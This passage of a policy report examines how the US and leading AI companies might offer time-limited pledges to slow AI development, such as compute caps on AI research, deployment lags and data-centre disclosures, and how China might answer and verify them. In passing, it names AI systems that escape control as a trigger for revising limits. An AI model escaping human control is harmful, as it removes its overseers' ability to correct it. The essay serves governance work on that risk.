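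A short pledge needs less checking. If it ends before a cheater could catch up, the honest side can restart on schedule while still ahead. In Gan's main example, the leader could pause for six months without relying on intelligence, because the follower needs 12 months to catch up. The follower could still gain ground by cheating. Six months would be too long against a rival that could catch up in 4.4 months. The two sides could not simply keep renewing the pledge, because any secret progress in one period would carry over into the next.

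### Planning for the end

An end date can encourage developers to prepare for a burst of work afterward. Finke notes that companies confident that a limit will lapse can use the wait to get ready. Even a developer that does not prepare will restart with more chips. If its compute doubles every six months, it will have four times as much after a one-year pause.

Past treaties give little guidance on how to lift limits once they have served their purpose. Finke reviewed agreements on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none with specific criteria for doing so. They mostly set rules for a member that wants to leave early. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty required two years' notice, START required six months and New START required three.

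Finke recommends a five-year term for a formal agreement to limit training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or end it. A country could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because an outsider might be able to build a large data centre in that time, and members would need to be free to respond.

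Four months' notice would improve on the PNIs, which required none. But it protects the other countries only if the departing one waits out the four months. A government that had decided to cheat could start training at once on chips it already had.

Five years is also far longer than cooperation lasts in any version of Gan's main example. The comparison is imperfect because Finke's plan would limit the size of training runs without stopping all progress. Still, judging by Gan's model, such a long agreement would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of compute itself.

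### Losing the ability to restrain AI

Governments that wait too long may no longer be able to slow AI, even if they agree to. Barnett argues that they should act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because training is much easier to control than use. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but can run a copy on a few. If the model can do AI research by itself, a cheater with a stolen copy could make further progress using too little hardware for satellites to detect.

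Some of the obstacles Barnett describes are political, such as a state's refusal to accept inspections, and governments could overcome them later. They would find it harder to track down chips that had spread to many countries. Barnett thinks it almost impossible to reverse the release of a dangerous model or the discovery of more efficient training methods.

Efficiency gains also make hidden training easier. Barnett cites estimates suggesting that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a developer needs 100,000 chips to train a model today. Training an equally capable model in the same time would take 10,000 chips after about two years at the slow rate, or after less than seven months at the fast rate. A site with 10,000 chips is near the lower limit of what satellites can reliably find.

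A pause would slow these gains only if it also restricted research. Barnett thinks governments would need such restrictions for any restraint lasting more than a few months. Scher estimates, while calling the figure speculative, that making frontier research a crime might cut effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. A company's promise not to start a training run would do much less, because its researchers would continue their work.

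Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can predict a model's exact capabilities before training it. Barnett therefore advises governments to start tracking chips and keep chip production concentrated in a few places now, before they decide whether they want a pause.

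## How could an exchange of AI pledges be designed?

In 1991 Bush's officers chose their cuts within days, partly because they already knew which weapons the forces could do without. Nobody has drawn up a list of what could be given up in AI. A government or company that wanted to move first would have to find a step that gave up something real, that outsiders could check, and that it could accept even if nobody followed.

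### Advice from arms control

Drawing on their three cases, Bidgood and Revill recommend raising a step privately with the rival before announcing it. An American president could do this through the AI dialogue with China. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged Washington to send a serious signal about pacing at the September round, since important groups might not engage with the idea until one of the governments did. A few days' notice would also let Chinese officials ask their own laboratories what they could match. Gorbachev had only hours of notice and still replied in eight days, but he had wanted many of Bush's cuts for years.

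The first mover must also decide who gets the credit. Tong Zhao, in the study's annex, thinks Russia and China now resist a sensible proposal more strongly when it comes from the United States than from a third party. He suggests letting countries outside the main blocs, particularly in the Global South, champion new measures. Giving up credit would be hard for AI companies. Amodei's "race to the top", for example, depends on recruits and competitors noticing what Anthropic has done.

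Bidgood and Revill want the announcement to set out its scope and limits in detail. Russia's 2019 missile pledge was to last "until US weapons of this kind are deployed to the corresponding regions", which left unclear whether a temporary deployment would count. An AI pledge would need to specify which companies and sites it covered, what work it restricted, and whether it applied to military projects.

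They advise proving publicly that the step has been taken, whether or not the rival matches it or believes it. One announcement may not be enough. Sarah Erickson, another contributor, recommends regular reports, which an AI developer could publish monthly. She points out that Russia has put its pledge on weapons in space before the United Nations every year since 2014, and that two more states joined in 2025. The United States has put its anti-satellite pledge into only one resolution.

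Finally, the first mover should say what it would want from later negotiations and prepare for them. Appendix C of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sketches one hypothetical path. It starts with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders that rules out certain uses of AI, including first strikes with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. The declaration would build on a 2024 understanding between the two countries about keeping AI from controlling nuclear weapons. It would restrict how governments use AI without limiting how fast anyone develops it.

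### Promising not to use an advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use "restraint" in this narrower sense. They ask how the United States could convince other states that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could easily do so. The United States could keep such a promise while developing AI as fast as possible. The purpose of the promise would be to make a frightened rival less likely to attack before the American lead became overwhelming.

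They see two main obstacles. A promise that makes sense for the United States today may not hold once AI has made the country far more powerful, because the penalties for breaking it might then look trivial. A country's leaders and aims can also change, so even a sincere promise is little evidence of what a later president will do.

Spending money would not prove a government's good faith. A government that planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more than a peaceful one from keeping them calm, so it would spend as much and wait. Patell and Guest think it is more promising for a government to risk something it would lose by breaking its word. For example, the United States could place a large number of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest call this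 idea speculative and think Washington is very unlikely to accept it today.

Their nearer-term measures include writing respect for other states' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over a first strike. No single measure would be enough, but several together might reassure a rival that was unsure of American intentions to begin with.

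Slowing down may avoid part of the problem with spending money. A first mover that slows down gives up some of its lead, and a government that hoped to dominate others would value that lead more than a peaceful government would. A suspicious rival should therefore judge a step mainly by how much of the lead it gives up. By that standard, Anthropic's six-week training delay is a very small sacrifice.

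The US government would also have to include American companies in its pledge. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power, even though the laboratory belongs to a private firm. If Beijing still thinks this way, a pledge that did not cover companies would not reassure it.

### Five possible first steps

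| Step | Cost to the first mover | Can outsiders see it? | Exposure if nobody follows | Can the rival match it in its own way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a named training run | Low if research continues | Poorly, without evaluators inside the company | Low | Yes, but it could choose a run it was not ready to start |
| Cap the compute of any one run | High only if the cap is below the next planned run | Partly, from the size of data centres | Moderate | With difficulty, because the two sides have different amounts of compute |
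| Limit the use of AI and compute in AI research | High | Only with audits | Moderate, and grows with time | Yes, in proportion to its own compute |
| Publish data-centre locations | Low commercially, higher for security | Yes, but not whether the list is complete | Low in the race, higher in a war | Yes, though military sites would be a problem |
| Share safety research | Usually low | Yes | Low | Yes |

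A company can easily announce that it will delay a training run, but it gives up little by doing so because its researchers keep finding better methods. The unused improvements pile up, creating what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls a "software overhang". They can produce a sudden jump in capability when training resumes, and a rival might steal them in the meantime.

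A cap on the compute used in any one training run has the advantage of being a single number. But Finke notes that even a cap below what developers now use would not stop progress, since they would still find better data and methods. The range of efficiency gains Barnett cites implies that, three months after the cap began, a run at the cap would match one that had used 1.3 to 2.8 times as much compute at the start. The cap would also be hard to set fairly, since one that held back the largest American runs might let Chinese developers match the pledge without changing anything.

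Limits on AI research more directly address the concerns of people who want to slow AI. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their example, a company cuts this share from 64 to 19 percent, while raising the share for serving customers from 19 to 51 percent and the share for other research, such as safety, from 4 to 11 percent. The company might earn more at first, which should make the cap easier for its investors to accept, but it would still give up some of its lead. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by about a year the rapid acceleration they expect from automated AI research.

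The main alternative to a cap on AI R&D compute is a waiting period before a company may use a new model in its own research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a forum post (elifland and romeo, 2026), rates the two about equally, with a slight preference for caps. It argues that a cap slows progress immediately, that a waiting period has more lasting benefits, and that combining them would be best.

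Gan gives a reason for a country moving alone to start with the cap on research. In his example, a waiting period lowers the danger from the leader's own models but raises the danger to the world, because it slows the leader mostly at a late stage, when systems are very powerful and a racing follower can catch up. Reserving a minimum of compute for other work has much the same effect as the cap, and it spreads the delay more evenly over time.

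IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* favours a more cautious version, in which companies would shift resources away from automated research only if that research passed a threshold of severe risk. This would protect the benefits of AI progress while the danger remained hypothetical. But as a first move it would require no restraint until someone reached the threshold, so Beijing would learn little from it. Lifland also points out that under conditional rules one company might slow down while another did not, or a company might slow down one week and speed up the next.

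Any limit on research needs checks inside the company. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that American and European rules focus on systems that outside customers use, which are easier to see than those a company uses to automate its own research. Lifland wants auditors to confirm that a company is using its known chips as it says and that it has no others. For a waiting period, auditors would also have to confirm that the company was not using a competitor's newer model to do the research.

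Publishing data-centre locations would give auditors and foreign governments a list to check, though it would not slow anyone's AI development. Including the chips at each site would make the list more useful. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to include military data centres, and the list might help an enemy choose targets.

Sharing safety research is the easiest step to match. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If that is right, American results could be valuable to China. But a company will hold back methods that also make its models more capable, and a rival can accept the research without giving anything up. Safety research and data-centre lists would therefore work better alongside a cap than in place of one.

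### An illustration: 90 days

In this invented example, the American president persuades every leading American developer in February 2027 to make the same pledge, and privately tells Beijing about it in advance. Each company pledges that from 1 March to 29 May, the share of its compute used for capabilities research will be no more than a quarter of the usual share. Auditors calculate the usual share from the last three months of 2026, so no company can inflate it after hearing of the plan.

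The pledge covers pretraining, later training, experiments and research by AI agents, at every site the companies own or rent. It does not cover serving customers or safety work that appears on a published list. The government publicly states that its own classified projects are outside the pledge. On the first day, the companies publish their data-centre locations and audited starting figures. The auditors report every 30 days.

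The president invites China to take any of three steps for a similar period. It can cut research compute by the same proportion, keep new models out of AI research, or postpone opening a large, named data centre, which satellites could watch. China can also offer a list of its sites or share safety research, but these count as a partial answer because they would not slow AI development. The review date is 29 April, day 60.

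| Answer by 29 April | American response |
|---|---|
| Full: one of the three slowing steps, with evidence | Renew the cap for 90 days and open talks on joint checks |
| Partial: openness or safety research only | Let the cap lapse on 29 May, keep publishing the audits and offer a smaller exchange |
| None | Let the cap lapse on 29 May, publish the final audit and leave the invitation open |

On Gan's assumptions, cutting research compute to a quarter would halve the speed of progress. Over 90 days, each American company would lose about 45 days of progress. That is a quarter of a six-month lead over China, or an eighth of a twelve-month one. Anthropic's delay is likely to set progress back by far less.

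The companies would benefit from this even if China did nothing. Suppose each one also raised the share of its compute used for safety research from 5 percent to 20 percent, which Gan assumes would make that research 1.5 times as productive. The company would then do 90 days of faster safety work before reaching a level of capability that it would otherwise have reached in 45 days. On his figures, the danger from its models at each later level would be about 22 percent lower. The figures are assumptions, and they leave out the danger from Chinese models.

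An American slowdown might slow China's progress too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. In Gan's example, 81 percent of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's discoveries, but Gan did not measure that figure.

### Where the plan could fail

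The wording is weakest where it separates safety research from capabilities research. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. A company could move staff and chips to such work, report them as safety research and believe it had kept its promise. The auditors could count every doubtful project as capabilities research, but Chinese officials would still have to trust their judgement. Christopher Park, who contributed to Bidgood and Revill's study, describes a similar difficulty with biological research, where more openness may not produce more confidence. He suggests that states disclose something narrower, such as how they review sensitive work. An AI company could likewise publish its rules for approving the use of new models in research.

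A company might also pledge a change it had already planned. If it meant to move compute to customers in March for a product launch, it would give up very little by pledging to do so. To guard against this, companies could give their evaluators a sealed training schedule every three months, before anyone proposed a pledge. The schedule would be opened after the pledge was made. Bush's package included weapons that START already required him to retire, and Moscow responded anyway. An offer that includes steps already planned or required can still work if the rival has its own reasons to accept, but it does little to convince a rival that has none.

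China might use the 90 days to catch up. One period is probably tolerable, but in Gan's model even a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead shortens the time the follower will later need to catch up. If the leader keeps advancing more slowly than the follower's own research does, the follower eventually overtakes it. In the example, the cap is therefore renewed only if there is a full answer, although Osgood would have advised continuing for longer.

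A leading American company's closest competitor may be another American company. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that lost 45 days could be overtaken. If one large developer refused to take part, the others would probably withdraw. The pledge should therefore start only once all the large developers have joined.

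The 90-day pledge would end well before the next presidential election, so a change of government is less of a threat to it than to a longer pledge. But if China answered and the two sides began renewing their pledges, each would have to wonder whether the next American president would continue. Patell and Guest's proposals for binding a government to its pledges would matter more then than at the start.

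### Should a pledge lapse or last?

A pledge that lapses on a fixed date limits what the first mover can lose. The first mover can also resume work after that date without breaking its word, so resuming need not look hostile. But a rival can wait for the date to pass, and a short sacrifice is weaker evidence of good intentions. Finke adds that a known end date gives everyone with a stake in renewal an occasion to lobby over it.

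A pledge that lasts until someone withdraws it is a stronger signal, because the first mover continues to accept its disadvantages and must act publicly to stop. The need to withdraw publicly also makes it riskier. A government that withdraws during a crisis may alarm its rival just when both need calm, and other states may dispute its right to leave. Finke gives the example of North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the United Nations does not recognise. An open-ended pledge can also remain in force after it has served its purpose if nobody has said what would make it unnecessary.

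Gorbachev's test moratorium of 1985 combined the two, because each renewal was a new sacrifice that he could have avoided by doing nothing.

The cap and the disclosures could end under different rules. The cap could lapse unless the president renewed it, because the United States would lose more of its lead the longer the cap lasted. The companies could promise to give four months' notice before they stopped publishing their audits. Finke recommends that notice period for withdrawing from a formal agreement, and it is shorter than most of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required. If China ignored the first offer, its officials could still consult a record of American compliance before answering a second.
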